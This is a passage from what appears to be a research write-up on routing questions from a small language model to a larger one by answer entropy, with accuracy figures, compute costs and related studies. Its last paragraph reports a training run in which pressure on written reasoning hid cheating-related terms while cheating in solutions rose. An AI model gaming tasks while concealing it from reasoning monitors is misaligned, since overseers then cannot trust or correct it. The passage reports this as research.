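| Pass on the 56% with the highest entropy | 52.8% |
| Perfect choice for every question | 57.2% |

Routing by entropy beat using the large model for everything because it kept some right answers to questions the large model would have gotten wrong. Of the roughly 140 questions passed to the large model, it corrected about 45 wrong answers and replaced six right answers with wrong ones, while 76 remained wrong. The large model's accuracy is low for grade-school problems, perhaps partly because the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens. Routing would have less room to improve on a better large model.

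The score had an AUROC of 87% for detecting the small model's errors but only 73% for identifying questions where the large model would correct them. Disagreement among the small model's answers doesn't directly show whether the large model can answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models failed on 72% of questions in a preliminary test, so passing a question to the large model would rarely have helped.

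Sampling also made the best policy compute-intensive. If a large-model answer takes 12 times as much compute as a small-model one, ten samples plus the large-model calls use as much compute per question as 16.7 small-model answers, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples, the total fell to 11.6 and accuracy was 52.0%. A score that needs only one output, such as fDBD, would avoid most of the compute used for sampling, but the experiment did not include one.

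Other tests of routing also gave mixed results. *JevCascade* (2026), which covers models that choose an option without writing out their reasoning, reports that routing by confidence beat random routing by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points on five data sources, but not on all those tested. In an experiment on marking students' work, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that the small model with the most to gain benefited little because its confidence hardly varied. Even with a good score, routing cannot correct an error that both models make, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes.

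Training a model to avoid flags can stop the flags without correcting the faulty reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the written reasoning made terms related to cheating 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.
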